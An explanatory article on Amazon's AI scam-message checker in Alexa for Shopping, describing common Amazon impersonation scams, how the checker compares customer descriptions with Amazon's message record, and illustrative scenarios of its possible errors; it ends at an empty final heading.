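# Amazon's AI scam-message checker in Alexa for Shopping

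## Fake Amazon messages and why they are hard to recognise

On 2 September 2026 Amazon gave its US customers a way to check whether an email, text or phone call in the company's name really came from Amazon. Customers describe the message or call to Alexa for Shopping, the AI shopping assistant in Amazon's app and on its website. The assistant compares the description with Amazon's record of what it has sent and answers yes, no or unable to verify. This feature, called "the checker" below, is meant to counter impersonation, which the PYMNTS article *Amazon Adds Alexa Scam Protection as Consumer Fraud Losses Rise* called one of scammers' most effective weapons.

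In an impersonation scam, a criminal pretends to be a company, public body or person the victim trusts. Many of these scams use phishing, which means using messages or websites that imitate a trusted sender to obtain passwords, payment details or money. Criminals often add spoofing, which means falsifying the sender address or phone number that the recipient sees. Some callers also ask for a one-time passcode, a single-use code that a company sends a customer to confirm a sign-in or payment, because a thief who already has the password may still need the code to get in. Amazon (2025) tells customers in its monthly scam bulletins that it will never request a password or passcode over the phone.

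Amazon is a convenient company to impersonate because so many people shop there. AARP, a US membership organisation for people over 50, points out in *What to Know About Amazon's New Scam Detection Tool* that a criminal who texts a fake recall notice to random numbers will reach plenty of real Amazon customers. These customers are more likely to click than other recipients.

### The recall text, from link to stolen login

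The fake recall notice was one of the most visible of these scams in 2026. Knutsson's *Amazon recall text scam comes with red flags* examines one copy line by line. It came from an unfamiliar number and opened with "Dear Amazon Customer". The sender referred to an item in a February 2026 order, gave a seventeen-digit order number, and claimed that a review had found the item well below quality standards. The sender told the customer to stop using the item and follow a link to request a refund, but never named the product. The order number can make it seem that the sender has seen the customer's account, but anyone can type one.

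In another version, which the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) described in a consumer alert, the scammers cite a "routine quality inspection" and tell the customer not to bother returning the item. This may help the scam, because a customer who had to arrange a return would probably open the real Amazon app and find no recall there.

The link leads to a counterfeit of Amazon's login page. Ramsey, in *New Amazon product recall scam to watch out for*, reported that the British consumer organisation Which? followed a link from a UK version of the text and found a page that carried Amazon's current branding and asked for the visitor's email address or phone number. The page also offered to open an account for anyone new to Amazon. Someone had registered the site only the week before, and Amazon confirmed to Which? that it was fake. A site that new may not yet be on any list of known fraudulent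 addresses.

Matarese and Nimmo (2026) explained in a report for a Cincinnati television station that when a customer types a username and password into such a page, criminals can use them to sign in to the real Amazon, buy things in the customer's name and charge the customer's card. According to Knutsson, the page may instead ask for card details on the pretext of "processing a refund", or the click may start a download of malicious software.

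Some recipients do stop in time. Kraus, a television reporter in Nashville, interviewed Taylor Frost Smith, a mother of three who got a recall text about something she had supposedly bought in December. Smith takes recalls seriously and registers her products to hear about them, which made her a good target. But the text struck her as odd, so she entered the order number in the Amazon app and asked Rufus, an Amazon AI assistant, whether there was a recall. There was none. Kantra (2026), in *Amazon warns that product recall text message is definitely a scam*, reported in August that the texts were spreading again and that police departments from Arkansas to North Carolina had issued warnings over the summer.

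### Other stories scammers tell

The recall is one of several pretexts. In the fake order scam, the criminal asks customers to confirm or dispute a purchase they never made, usually an expensive one. According to Amazon, this scam made up nearly half of the impersonation scams that customers worldwide reported to it in August 2024. In the account problem scam, the criminal claims that a payment has failed or that somebody has broken into the account, and threatens to suspend it. This scam made up 66% of the reports in November 2024. The mix seems to change considerably from month to month.

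Prime renewal scams work because few people remember when their annual membership payment is due. The scammer sends an email announcing an automatic renewal at a surprisingly high price, with a "cancel subscription" button. The button leads to another fake login page, according to AARP's *The Best Weapon Against Amazon-Related Scams*, and victims who log in to avoid the charge give the scammer their password.

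The refund call is more elaborate, and the losses can be larger because the criminal stays on the line. *Amazon tops list of impersonated businesses* (FTC, 2021) describes a scam that starts with a message about suspicious activity and a number to call. The person who answers poses as an Amazon employee and persuades the customer to grant remote access to a computer or phone, supposedly so that Amazon can pay a refund. The scammer then pretends to have typed a couple of extra zeros and asks for the difference back. To make the mistake look real, some scammers open the victim's online banking and move the victim's own money from savings to checking, where it looks like an incoming payment. Some have begged, saying Amazon would fire them if the money did not come back. Others have told victims to buy gift cards and send pictures of the numbers on the back, calling them "blocking codes" that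 would keep hackers out.

Scammers' aims change too. In the UK edition of its bulletins, Amazon (2025) reported that attempts to get into customers' accounts fell from 37% of reported scams in April 2025 to 29% in May, while attempts to trick people into paying rose from 28% to 38%. Learning to guard a password therefore protects customers from only some of these scams.

### Why appearance is poor evidence

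Knutsson advises looking for red flags, and that recall text had plenty: a strange number, a generic greeting, no product name, and a link to a jumble of letters. This is sensible advice that will catch a lot of careless fakes. But most of these flaws come from carelessness, and a more diligent criminal could name a popular product, or find the recipient's name in a public database and put it at the top.

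The sender's number is not a reliable guide either. The recall text that Which? examined came from a UK mobile number, and Ramsey thought the scammers had probably spoofed it, making the text appear to come from someone else's number. According to AARP, the fraud-tracking website Scamicide has found that some recall texts appear to come from an Amazon number. Scammers can also fake caller ID, so a call that shows Amazon's number may not be from Amazon.

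The link is harder to fake, because criminals cannot normally put their own login page on Amazon's domain. Amazon tells customers that its legitimate web addresses contain its domain name, but a criminal can put the same characters at the front of a longer address that belongs to somebody else, and a hurried reader on a small screen may not look past them. Customers also cannot use this check on a phone call, which has no link.

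AI has made good imitations easier to produce. Steven Weisman, who runs Scamicide, told AARP that with AI "it is simple" to create a very legitimate-looking counterfeit of Amazon's website. The Better Business Bureau (BBB, 2026), a North American organisation that collects scam reports from the public, notes that scammers can also use AI to draft persuasive messages, correct grammar, personalise their approach and answer a victim's questions quickly. Clumsy English used to be a fair warning sign, but scammers can now remove it with almost no effort.

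No one knows how many fake Amazon messages are made with the help of AI. BBB searched the written accounts in its scam reports for AI-related words and found a notable increase, but it cautioned that people may just be talking about AI more. The search also picks up complaints about robocalls and chatbots, and it misses every case in which the victim didn't notice the AI. BBB adds that AI-detection tools may not be reliable for checking suspicious messages. Even a perfect detector would not show whether a message is a scam, since honest companies write with AI too.

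Urgency is another warning sign, perhaps the most widely taught. Amazon's UK bulletin says, "If you're feeling pressured to act quickly, it's probably a scam." That advice is probably right, but real security alerts also ask for quick action, with good reason. KSL's *Amazon launches AI tool to help customers spot fake messages* describes how an intruder used Renee Stevens's Amazon account to order a $2,000 laptop for delivery to Texas, presumably paying with another person's stolen card. Stevens found out because Amazon sent an alert telling her to change her passwords. If she had applied the rule about urgency strictly, she would have deleted that genuine alert.

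Amazon does send texts about account security, payments and orders, so customers cannot protect themselves by ignoring every text. When a criminal copies these alerts well, customers cannot tell a fake from a real alert by wording or appearance, so they are more likely to believe the fake or dismiss a real warning.

### How large the problem is

People in the US reported losing $3.5 billion to impersonation scams in 2025, nearly three times the 2020 figure (FTC, 2026). Nearly $1 billion of that went to criminals posing as businesses, up from $866 million in 2024, and those posing as banks took the most. The FTC received more than a million reports of impersonation scams that year (FTC consumer notice, 2026). Roughly four in five people who filed these reports said they had lost no money (Quartz, 2026).

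These totals are best read as a minimum, because they count only reported losses and few victims report. The FTC's *Who's who in scams* (2024) cites a study in which only 4.8% of people who had experienced mass-market consumer fraud complained to a Better Business Bureau or a government body. Adjusting for underreporting, the FTC has estimated that all fraud may have cost US consumers as much as $195.9 billion in 2024, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*.

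Amazon's share is harder to determine. The fullest count dates from July 2020 through June 2021, when about 96,000 people reported to the FTC that someone posing as Amazon had targeted them. Nearly 6,000 of them (about 6%) said they had lost money. Their reported losses totaled more than $27 million, with a median of $1,000. People aged 60 and over were more than four times as likely as younger people to report a loss, and their median loss was $1,500, compared with $814 for younger people.

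The FTC counted about 34,000 reports for Amazon in 2023, second to about 52,000 for the retailer Best Buy and its Geek Squad repair service. The Amazon figure cannot be compared with the much higher earlier one, which covers every source that feeds Consumer Sentinel, the FTC's shared database of complaints. For 2023 the agency left out reports that came through other organisations.

The FTC's *Top 50 Companies Receiving Consumer Sentinel Network Complaints* (2025), a monthly ranking, placed Amazon first in August 2025 with 7,128 complaints, under the code "Business Imposters". In June 2021, near the height of the earlier wave, there were 9,796 reports of Amazon impersonation. A single month cannot establish a trend, and the ranking does not show how many people lost money, but it gives little reason to think the problem has gone away.

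Fake jobs, a rather different scam, made up 59.4% of the 1,361 reports of Amazon impersonation in BBB's data for 2025. Only PayPal was impersonated more often. The criminal poses as an Amazon recruiter and asks the applicant to pay a start-up fee or buy a "starter kit". Text messages accounted for 56% of the Amazon cases and email for only 7%, whereas Amazon's own customers, reporting to Amazon in the second half of 2024, named email most often. This may be because job seekers complain to BBB and shoppers complain to Amazon. Neither set of percentages should be taken as representative of all fake Amazon messages.

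### What the 360,000 figure counts

To explain why it built the checker, Amazon wrote in its launch announcement that "every year, 360,000 customers" contact customer service to ask whether a message from Amazon is real. Abigail Bishop, the company's head of external relations for scam prevention, told KSL that "last year, over 360,000 customers" had asked. Her figure is a minimum for a single year. The announcement presents a steady annual rate, which would need several years of figures to support it, and Amazon gave none. AARP's article reports that Amazon receives 360,000 messages from customers but gives no period. Bishop's wording is the most specific and probably the safest to rely on.

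On any of these wordings, the figure counts customers who were unsure, about a thousand a day, rather than scams. Some were asking about a fake and others about a real delivery notice or security alert, but Amazon didn't say how many were in each group, either in the announcement or in Bishop's remarks to KSL. The figure also excludes people who believed a fake without asking and people who deleted a genuine message unread.

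## How the checker in Alexa for Shopping works

Amazon built the checker so that customers unsure about a message can ask a chatbot instead of customer service. The chatbot, Alexa for Shopping, mainly helps people buy things. According to the trade publication Digital Commerce 360, it compares products, shows price histories, finds deals, and can add items to a cart or shop on the customer's behalf. Amazon made the chatbot by combining Rufus, the AI shopping assistant it released in 2024, with Alexa+, a newer version of its voice assistant that uses generative AI.

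Amazon launched Alexa for Shopping in May 2026. Chain Store Age's *Amazon verifies Alexa shopping communications* gives the date once as May 2025 and once as May 2026, but the earlier year looks like a mistake because a September 2026 Digital Commerce 360 article dates the launch to "May" without giving a year. Chain Store Age also reports that Amazon discontinued Rufus as part of the launch. The Nashville mother had asked Rufus whether there was a recall, whereas the new checker assesses whether Amazon sent the text.

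### From the US to Germany and Italy

The checker launched in the US on 2 September, the same week as a feature that alerts customers to new releases. Amazon said the checker would reach other regions "over time", without naming countries or dates.

The checker is part of Alexa for Shopping, so it could not launch in a country before the assistant did. Sky TG24's *Alexa per lo Shopping arriva in Italia, cos'è e come funziona* (2026) reported the assistant's arrival in Italy on 11 November, and Hesse (2026), in *Alexa für Shopping*, reported its launch in Germany and Austria a day later. The checker followed about three weeks later. On 2 December, Hesse (2026), in *Amazon Alexa für Shopping prüft jetzt verdächtige Nachrichten*, reported that German customers could use it immediately, and Damaschini (2026), in *SMS sospetto da Amazon?*, explained how it works in Italy. Dosi (2026), in *Alexa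 per lo Shopping ora verifica se i messaggi Amazon sono veri*, remarked that the assistant had hardly had time to become part of Italians' habits.

By 5 December 2026, the checker was available in at least three countries. Austrian customers probably have it as well, because they got the assistant at the same time as German customers and through the same website, but Hesse's report on the checker doesn't mention Austria. Customers in other countries can still use Amazon's verification email address or web form.

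### Where a customer finds it

In the Amazon app, US customers tap a small blue cursive "a" in the bottom right corner of the screen, according to AARP. In a web browser, they log in and click the "Alexa for Shopping" button in the toolbar at the top. The icon is in roughly the same places in the Italian version, Sky TG24 reports, though customers may have to update the app first. Customers type their question into the same chat they use for product questions.

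Customers have to be signed in to an Amazon account. They don't need a Prime membership or an Echo, Amazon's smart speaker, according to Hesse.

People should open the Amazon app or type Amazon's address into the browser themselves, as the consumer news site ConsumerAffairs advises, rather than follow a link in the suspicious message. AARP also warns against finding the site through a search engine, because the results might include fake Amazon sites.

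It is unclear whether the check works on an Echo speaker. Whittaker (2026), in *PSA*, an article for a weekly security newsletter, says that customers can ask Alexa questions such as "did Amazon call me?" on an Echo. Amazon's launch announcement doesn't mention speakers, and its general scam-advice page lists only the website and the shopping app. Whittaker was writing about a recent message from Amazon to its customers, so the claim may well come from the company, but the article doesn't describe anyone trying it. AARP and Hesse both point out that the check doesn't require an Alexa device, but it could still work on one. For now, the app and the website are the safer choice.

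### A query, step by step

Suppose a customer received a text yesterday about a delivery problem, with a link to rearrange the delivery. Without tapping the link, the customer opens the app and types one of Amazon's sample questions, "Did Amazon send me a text about a delivery problem yesterday?"

That question gives the channel, the subject and the day, but Amazon asks for more detail about where the message came from, when it arrived and what it said. The Verge's *Amazon's AI assistant can now spot fake emails from the company* quotes a more precise example from Amazon, in which the customer asks whether Amazon has just texted a one-time passcode from the number 98626 and gives the approximate time. AARP suggests a similarly detailed question about an email that arrived at noon from an address with a stray "1" after Amazon's name and demanded a Prime renewal.

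If the customer leaves out such details, the assistant may ask for them, according to AARP and ConsumerAffairs. For example, Amazon might have texted this customer yesterday morning to warn that a parcel would be late, and a scammer might have sent the text with the link that afternoon. Both fit the description "a text about a delivery problem yesterday", so the sender's number and the hour would help to tell them apart.

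The assistant then compares the description with Amazon's record of sent messages. Amazon says this record includes every communication it has sent, with billions of messages from its teams around the world. The assistant compares the sender, content, timing and formatting. For the delivery text, it would check whether Amazon sent a text about a delivery problem from that number yesterday afternoon, and whether the layout matches what the customer received.

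The formatting comparison is harder to explain, because a customer who describes a text in their own words conveys almost nothing about its layout. The comparison seems to require the message itself. Customers can presumably paste the words into the chat, but Amazon's instructions only tell them to describe what they received.

Amazon doesn't say whether the checker accepts screenshots. According to Chain Store Age, the assistant does accept photographs for visual search, which lets a customer find a product by taking a picture of it. But recognising a product is a different task from finding one text message among billions. A customer who tries a screenshot would be wise to type out the number, time and wording as well.

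A record check looks for a message in the supposed sender's own log of what it sent. Many other scam detectors use a content check, judging a message by its wording, links, sender and other visible features. Amazon draws the same contrast in its announcement, saying that other tools look for suspicious web addresses or common scam language, while only Amazon can confirm whether a message came from its systems. This is fair, because outsiders don't have Amazon's log. A record check also avoids the main difficulty with judging messages by appearance, because even a perfect copy of a delivery notice won't be in the log if Amazon never sent it.

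Press descriptions leave some doubt about whether the checker relies only on the record. ConsumerAffairs writes that the system compares the customer's details with the record and "also examines" the sender, content, timing and formatting, which suggests a separate content check. Amazon says the AI analyses these features to make the comparison. Amazon's account is more authoritative, but it doesn't rule out a separate content check.

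### The three answers

The answer arrives within seconds. Amazon's announcement gives the wording of a yes and a no, and describes what comes with each answer.

| Answer | Wording | What comes with it |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | "Yes, this message is an official Amazon communication." | The message's type, source, date and time, with tips on securing the account |
| No | The message "does not appear to match any official Amazon communication", with the qualification "based on the information provided" | Advice to check orders in the app, to contact Amazon through its support page, and not to click links or reply |
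| Unable to verify | A statement that the tool cannot confirm the message | Advice to ask again with more specific information, or to try the verification email address |

When the checker answers yes, it also gives security tips, which include setting up passkeys and two-step verification. Passkeys let customers sign in the way they unlock their device instead of with a password. Two-step verification requires a second proof of identity after the password.

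When the assistant answers yes, the list of details is probably the most useful part of the answer for the customer with the delivery text. If the assistant confirms a delivery notice from yesterday at 9 a.m. but the customer's text arrived at 4 p.m., the assistant has found a different message, which a customer who reads only the "yes" would miss.

Amazon says the tool confirms that a message is genuine only when it is "completely certain". It does not promise the same certainty when the tool reports a message as not genuine. That result depends on what the customer typed. If the customer gives the wrong day for a delivery text or misreads the number, the assistant may find no match and wrongly report a text from Amazon as not genuine.

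It is sensible for the checker to err toward flagging genuine messages as scams. If it reports a fraudulent message as genuine, a customer who trusts that answer may follow the link and give away a password. Wrongly flagging a delivery message does less harm, especially if the customer takes the checker's advice to look at the order in the app, where a real problem would probably show up. Wrongly flagging a break-in warning could be more serious, because the customer might ignore it when a quick response is needed.

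Amazon sometimes describes a negative answer less cautiously. Its announcement also calls this answer "not from Amazon", and Amazon's Abigail Bishop told KSL that the assistant will tell customers "definitively" either way. When AARP tried an email it had made up, the assistant called it a scam and an apparent phishing attempt. The record could show only that Amazon hadn't sent the email, so the assistant must have relied on something else to call it phishing, perhaps the email's wording or an assumption that anyone who uses Amazon's name falsely is a scammer.

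The Italian labels are closer to what a search of the record can establish. Coinlabs' *Amazon, Alexa verifica gli SMS sospetti su pacchi e ordini* (2026), which draws on a report by the technology site Techzilla, lists them as "authentic", "does not match" and "insufficient information". "Does not match" describes the result of the search but not why nothing matched.

The difference between a no and "unable to verify" is less clear. Coinlabs and ConsumerAffairs both attribute the latter to a lack of information, which suggests that the customer hasn't given enough detail. But if the tool returns a yes only when it is certain, it might return either a no or "unable to verify" for a near miss, such as a delivery text that matches the record in subject and day but not in the sender's number. Amazon doesn't explain which, so a customer who gets "unable to verify" can't tell whether the assistant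 found nothing or found something close. Coinlabs advises treating the message as suspicious in the meantime, which seems right in both cases.

### Checking a phone call

A caller claiming to work for Amazon could report the delivery problem by phone and spoof the caller ID to show a real Amazon number, but spoofing doesn't add a call to Amazon's records.

KSL explains that a customer can log on and ask about a scam call, and the assistant would be able to find that nobody from Amazon had placed it. "It's not just the number," Bishop said, adding that the check uses the information "associated with that experience". Bishop didn't list this information, but it presumably includes when the call took place and what the caller wanted, since a customer can report both and Amazon could compare them with its own account of the call.

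The check should therefore work against a caller who has copied Amazon's number, if Amazon logs all the calls its staff make. It may be less precise for calls than for emails or texts, because the customer has to recall what the caller said instead of repeating the exact words of a message. Amazon doesn't say whether its record includes the content of calls or only details such as the time and the number.

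One of Amazon's sample questions is about a caller who offered a refund, but it doesn't include the caller's phone number or the time of the call. The assistant might still be able to answer if Amazon hadn't called the customer recently. If Amazon had called that week about something else, the assistant would need more information.

A customer can also ask during a call, such as one from a refund scammer, since the answer takes only seconds. Hanging up first is safer, because a scammer who hears that the customer is checking can make up a reason not to check.

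Amazon's scam-advice page lists emails, texts, WhatsApp messages and phone calls as things customers can ask the assistant about. It also names social media as a place where impersonators approach people, but doesn't list social media messages as something the assistant can check.

### What Amazon has not disclosed

Amazon has explained what the checker compares but has said very little about the technology behind it. Judging from Amazon's examples, the record must contain each message's type, source, date and time, because the checker gives customers these details when it confirms a message. The record must also take in new messages quickly, probably within minutes, or the checker would be of little use for a passcode that has just arrived. Customers can ask in ordinary language, so a language model presumably turns their questions into queries the system can run.

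Amazon hasn't named that model or said whether it also decides if a message matches. If it does, there is a risk of false matches, because a generative model, unlike an ordinary database search, can describe an entry that doesn't exist. Amazon may well have designed the checker to report a match only when there is a real entry, since its promise to be "completely certain" would otherwise be hard to keep, but it hasn't described any such safeguard.

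The threshold for a match is also unknown. "Completely certain" can't mean word-for-word agreement if customers can give only the gist of a message, so the checker has to allow some differences, such as a paraphrase or a time that is off by twenty minutes. The more differences it allows, the more easily a scam text could pass for a similar message that Amazon sent, but if it allows very few, more customers with genuine messages will get a no or an "unable to verify".

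Amazon also hasn't said how far back the record goes. Its phrase "every message Amazon has sent" suggests there is no cut-off, but the sample questions that mention a time are about today or yesterday. If a customer asks about a two-year-old email and the answer is no, they can't tell whether Amazon never sent it or the record doesn't go back that far.

For the delivery text, the most important gap in the record is messages from couriers. Amazon describes the record as covering messages from its own systems and teams, but an outside courier carrying an Amazon parcel may send texts from its own systems. If the courier sent the text, an answer of no would be accurate but misleading, because the delivery problem is real and the customer may lose the parcel by ignoring it.

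Messages from marketplace sellers, the independent businesses that sell through Amazon's site, raise the same difficulty. Amazon might have a record of a message sent through its site, but it would have no obvious way to know about an email the seller sent directly.

Amazon also doesn't say whether job applicants can use the checker to verify an offer. This matters because many of the Amazon cases reported to the Better Business Bureau involved fake jobs. If the checker's record literally includes everything Amazon has sent, it would include emails from recruiters, but Amazon's sample questions are all about orders, payments, memberships and accounts.

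The checker very likely searches only the signed-in customer's messages, though Amazon doesn't say so. Customers have to sign in, and several of the sample questions are about what Amazon sent "me". If the checker searched all customers' messages, a yes would be nearly useless, because Amazon surely texts somebody about a delivery problem every day. The reply could also reveal details of a stranger's messages.

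If the search does cover only the customer's own account, people who share a household could get wrong answers about each other's messages. For example, someone who sees a delivery text on a partner's phone and checks it from their own account could be told that Amazon didn't send it, even if it did. The partner would need to check it from the account that placed the order.

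## How far the checker's answers can be trusted

Amazon hasn't explained what the checker counts as a match, so outsiders can judge it only by its results, and they have very few. AARP published a test the week the checker launched, but it used only one email.

### One invented email

AARP's staff made up an email and asked the assistant about it. The reply began, "This email was not from Amazon — it is a scam." The assistant also told them not to click any links or provide payment information, to delete the email immediately, and to report it by forwarding it to Amazon. A customer following this advice would need to forward the email before deleting it.

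The answer was right, since Amazon hadn't sent the email. But a tool that called every message a scam would have passed the same test. AARP doesn't report asking the checker about genuine messages, so we can't tell from its test how often the checker recognises them.

One success is weak evidence even of how well the checker catches fakes, because a tool that caught only half of them would pass a one-email test half the time. Even a tester who asked about 100 genuine messages and saw no false alarms (genuine messages reported as not genuine) could be 95% confident only that the false-alarm rate was below about 3%.

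The assistant may also have reached its verdict without Amazon's record. AARP doesn't give the description it typed in, but if that description resembled the sample question in the same article, about an address with a stray "1" after Amazon's name, any chatbot might have guessed the answer from the address. A more revealing test would use an invented email with no suspicious details, such as a note without links saying a parcel will arrive on Thursday. A record check should still find no match, but a tool that went by appearance would probably find nothing wrong. Customers could also test genuine old Amazon emails from their own inboxes, describing each one first in full and then vaguely.

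The reply AARP received is much blunter than Amazon's published wording, which says only that no match was found and qualifies even that. A message without a match isn't necessarily a scam, because the customer may have misremembered the day or a legitimate courier may have sent it.

Amazon had published its wording that same week, so a later revision probably doesn't explain the difference. It seems more likely that a language model writes each reply from scratch. If so, customers can't count on seeing the qualification.

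AARP's test seems to be the only published one. KSL interviewed Amazon's Abigail Bishop about the checker, Whittaker recommended it to newsletter readers, and ConsumerAffairs and Hesse explained what it does, but none of them reports trying it on a message.

Amazon gives no accuracy figures for the checker in its launch announcement or on its scam-advice page. It promises that the checker will confirm a message only when "completely certain", but it hasn't published how often those confirmations are right. Without such figures, the best way to judge the checker is to work through the situations where customers are likely to use it.

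### A fake delivery text

For *New Amazon tool helps shoppers spot fake package delivery texts*, Matarese and Hanford-Ostmann (2026) interviewed shoppers who had received suspicious delivery messages. The interviews took place in October 2026, around Amazon's Big Deal Days sale. One shopper had seen texts about delayed packages, and others had received texts claiming that they owed money on a delivery or needed to call a number. AARP describes a version in which the customer has to pay a fee to fix a problem with a shipment.

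The checker is well suited to detecting this scam. The customer can copy the text's number, time and wording into the chat, and Amazon's record should contain nothing that matches. The customer can also safely act on an answer of "no", because they can still look at the order in the app.

The main danger is that the checker answers yes about a different text from the one the customer is asking about. The risk is greatest during a sale, when a customer waiting for five parcels may get several genuine texts in a day. The customer can avoid this by mentioning any demand for money. Amazon says it takes payment only in its app, on its website and in its physical stores, so a text that asks the customer to pay a fee by phone or on another website is suspect even if the checker answers yes.

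Amazon also suggests in its scam bulletins that customers turn on notifications in its app, so that it can send one alongside a text to show that the text is real. A scammer who can send texts from a false number still can't send notifications through Amazon's app. A missing notification is weaker evidence that a text is fake, since the customer may have turned notifications off or swiped this one away.

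### A real security alert, described vaguely

Amazon alerted Renee Stevens after an intruder used her account to order a $2,000 laptop. Her case shows the harm a false alarm could do. Amazon sent the alert some months before it launched the checker, but suppose Stevens had been able to ask it, "I got a message saying someone hacked my account. Was that Amazon?"

Stevens's question would have left out the time, the sender, whether the message was an email or a text, and the alert's most distinctive feature, the instruction to change her passwords. The assistant should respond by asking for details or saying that it can't verify the message. Answering no would be a false alarm. A reply like the one AARP received would have told Stevens to delete the message that revealed the fraud.

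The intruder would then have had more time in her account. Elliott (2026), in *Amazon locked my account after a hacker stole my gift cards*, describes a hacker who changed the phone number and email address on an older customer's account and took $255 in gift cards. The customer couldn't get back in for a month. The case doesn't involve the checker, but it shows why the first alert matters, since an intruder who has replaced the contact details may receive the later warnings.

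Other software has already made a similar mistake. KSL's *Locked out after a hack?* reports that a hacker took over a woman's Amazon account. Amazon was sending her the codes she needed to reset her password and regain access, but her phone had filtered them into a spam folder.

A vague question can also produce the opposite error, a missed scam, in which the checker reports a fraudulent message as genuine. CyberGuy's *Fake Amazon email targets shoppers before Prime Day* describes a fake account warning with Amazon's name, a yellow sign-in button and a footer that appeared to show an Amazon link. The scammers may have wanted the recipient's driver's licence or passport as well as the password. If Amazon had sent the same customer a real security alert that day, "an email about a problem with my account" would describe both messages. The checker might then confirm the real alert while the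 customer was looking at the fake one.

A customer can limit the harm from either error by leaving the message alone, opening the account through the app, checking for unfamiliar orders or changed details, and changing the password there if anything seems wrong. Stevens would probably have found the laptop in her order history. AARP tells readers that only legitimate purchases appear there, which makes it a good test for an order that a scammer has made up. But an order that an intruder places through the customer's account appears there too, so a customer who finds an unfamiliar order has reason to worry.

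Amazon's published advice for customers when the checker answers no includes checking their orders in the app, which could let them recover from a false alarm quite quickly. The reply that AARP quotes doesn't include that advice.

### A real passcode and a fake caller

A correct answer can also leave a customer in danger. Suppose a criminal gets a customer's Amazon password, perhaps through a fake recall page, and enters it on the real Amazon website. Amazon texts the customer a one-time passcode. Then someone who claims to work for Amazon calls the customer, mentions a suspicious sign-in and asks for the code.

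The timing makes the call convincing. The criminal often knows a code is arriving because their own sign-in attempt triggered it (ConsumerAffairs, 2026).

If the customer asks the checker whether Amazon sent the passcode, the correct answer is yes. Customers may well ask this, as a picture from Amazon in AARP's article shows someone asking the assistant whether a one-time password request is legitimate. A caller could encourage the customer to check, since a yes would make the caller seem honest. This is speculation, but a scammer would lose nothing by trying it.

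Amazon says every response includes safety guidance, which is a partial safeguard. Its example is a reminder that Amazon never asks for a password or passcode over the phone. If customers saw that reminder when the checker confirmed that a message was from Amazon, they might stop in time. But the tips Amazon lists for confirmed messages are about passkeys and two-step verification, which are less useful to someone on the phone with a scammer.

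The customer would do better to ask about the call, for which the checker should find no match.

Criminals use the same method to break into financial accounts. The FBI's *Account Takeover Fraud via Impersonation of Financial Institution Support* (2025) describes how they pose as support staff and persuade the account owner to reveal the password and passcode. They then sign in to the real website, reset the password and quickly move the money, often to accounts linked to cryptocurrency wallets, which makes it hard to trace.

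The FBI's complaint centre received more than 5,100 complaints about account takeovers between January 2025 and the bureau's warning that November, with losses of more than $262 million. That is roughly $51,000 per complaint, but the figures don't show what a typical Amazon customer would lose. They include businesses, cover bank, payroll and health savings accounts, and count some scams that used fake websites instead of phone calls.

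Amazon says 28% of the impersonation scams that customers worldwide reported to it in 2025 involved attempts to get into their accounts. Customers often describe an unexpected call about an account problem, in which the caller asks them to install software or share a one-time password to fix it.

A genuine message doesn't mean the customer is safe. A record check can establish that Amazon sent a message, but not who caused Amazon to send it or what that person plans to do next. If Amazon had emailed Stevens a confirmation of the laptop order, that email would have been genuine too. A receipt for gift cards that a scammer had talked a customer into buying would also be genuine. The checker should answer yes in both cases, but the customer would be wrong to feel reassured.

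Customers can protect themselves from the passcode scam without the checker. Military Consumer, a US government consumer advice website, recommends treating anyone who asks for an account verification code as a scammer. ConsumerAffairs adds that people should read the whole text instead of just looking for the six digits, because it often states what the code is for and warns against sharing it. They should also reject any sign-in request they didn't start, since tapping "Approve" can do the same damage as reading out a code. Customers who requested a code should enter it only in the app or website where they requested it.

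Even if nobody calls, an unexpected code may mean that somebody is trying to get into the account, so the customer should open the official app and check for unfamiliar activity. Someone who has already shared a code should change the password at once, then look for unknown devices, purchases and changes to the contact details.

### Couriers and marketplace sellers

One of Amazon's sample questions is about a person who texted from an unfamiliar number about a package: "Is that Amazon?" A no would be accurate whether the sender was an outside courier or a criminal posing as one, so it wouldn't help the customer tell a real courier's text from a fake. Both are plausible, since AARP notes many delivery scams involving UPS and the US Postal Service. The customer can check the order in the Amazon app for a delivery problem.

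Marketplace messages carry a different risk, because a criminal can send one through Amazon's own messaging system. In *Is this a real Amazon verification email sent to me*, a post on Amazon's European seller forum, Caspers_co asked about a message that claimed to be an Amazon request to verify the seller's account. It had arrived through the system that buyers and sellers use to write to each other. Another seller replied that a message like this sent through that system would certainly be a scam, and an Amazon moderator confirmed that it wasn't a genuine request from Amazon.

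In this case Amazon delivered the message but didn't write it. Although the target was a seller, a dishonest seller could presumably use the same system to write to a shopper in Amazon's name. If Amazon's record includes the messages it passes on, the checker could find a perfect match for a criminal's message and answer yes.

Amazon may well have prevented this, for example by keeping these messages out of the record or marking them with the seller's name, but it hasn't explained how the checker treats them. A customer who gets a yes should therefore check the source given with it, because if the source is a seller, Amazon hasn't vouched for what the message says.

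### How often a no could be wrong

Amazon hasn't published the figures needed to calculate how often the checker is wrong, but an invented example shows which figures matter. Suppose customers ask about 1,000 messages, of which 700 are fake and 300 genuine. The checker answers no to 686 of the fake messages (98%) and 9 of the genuine ones (3%). Of those 695 negative answers, 9 (1.3%) are false alarms.

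Now suppose that customers describe their messages vaguely, and the checker answers no to 20% of the genuine ones instead of 3%. Then 60 of its 746 negative answers, or 8%, are false alarms. The checker still catches fakes just as well, so a test that used only fakes wouldn't show the change.

The mix of messages also affects how far the checker's answers can be trusted. The table adds a case in which most of the messages are genuine. All the figures in the table are invented.

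| Messages checked | Genuine messages that get a no | Negative answers | False alarms | Share of negative answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 fake, 300 genuine | 3% | 695 | 9 | 1.3% |
| 700 fake, 300 genuine | 20% | 746 | 60 | 8% |
| 300 fake, 700 genuine | 3% | 315 | 21 | 6.7% |
| 300 fake, 700 genuine | 20% | 434 | 140 | 32% |

In the last row, almost a third of the negative answers are wrong. Nobody outside Amazon knows which row is closest to the truth, because the company hasn't said what share of customers' questions concern genuine messages. That share may also rise if asking a chatbot is easier than contacting customer service, because people may start to check messages they only slightly doubt, and more of those are likely to be genuine.

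The last column can also make the checker look too reliable. In the second row, only 8% of negative answers are wrong, but a customer with a genuine message has a 20% chance of getting a negative answer, which is the relevant figure for someone in Stevens's position.

In the second row, 14 fakes don't get a no. If the checker is as strict as Amazon promises, all 14 get "unable to verify". But suppose 7 of them get a yes, along with the 240 genuine messages that didn't get a no. Then 7 of the 247 yes answers, or about 3%, would be wrong. That share is small, but each of those seven customers would have Amazon's assurance that a scam was genuine.

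### What the experts advise

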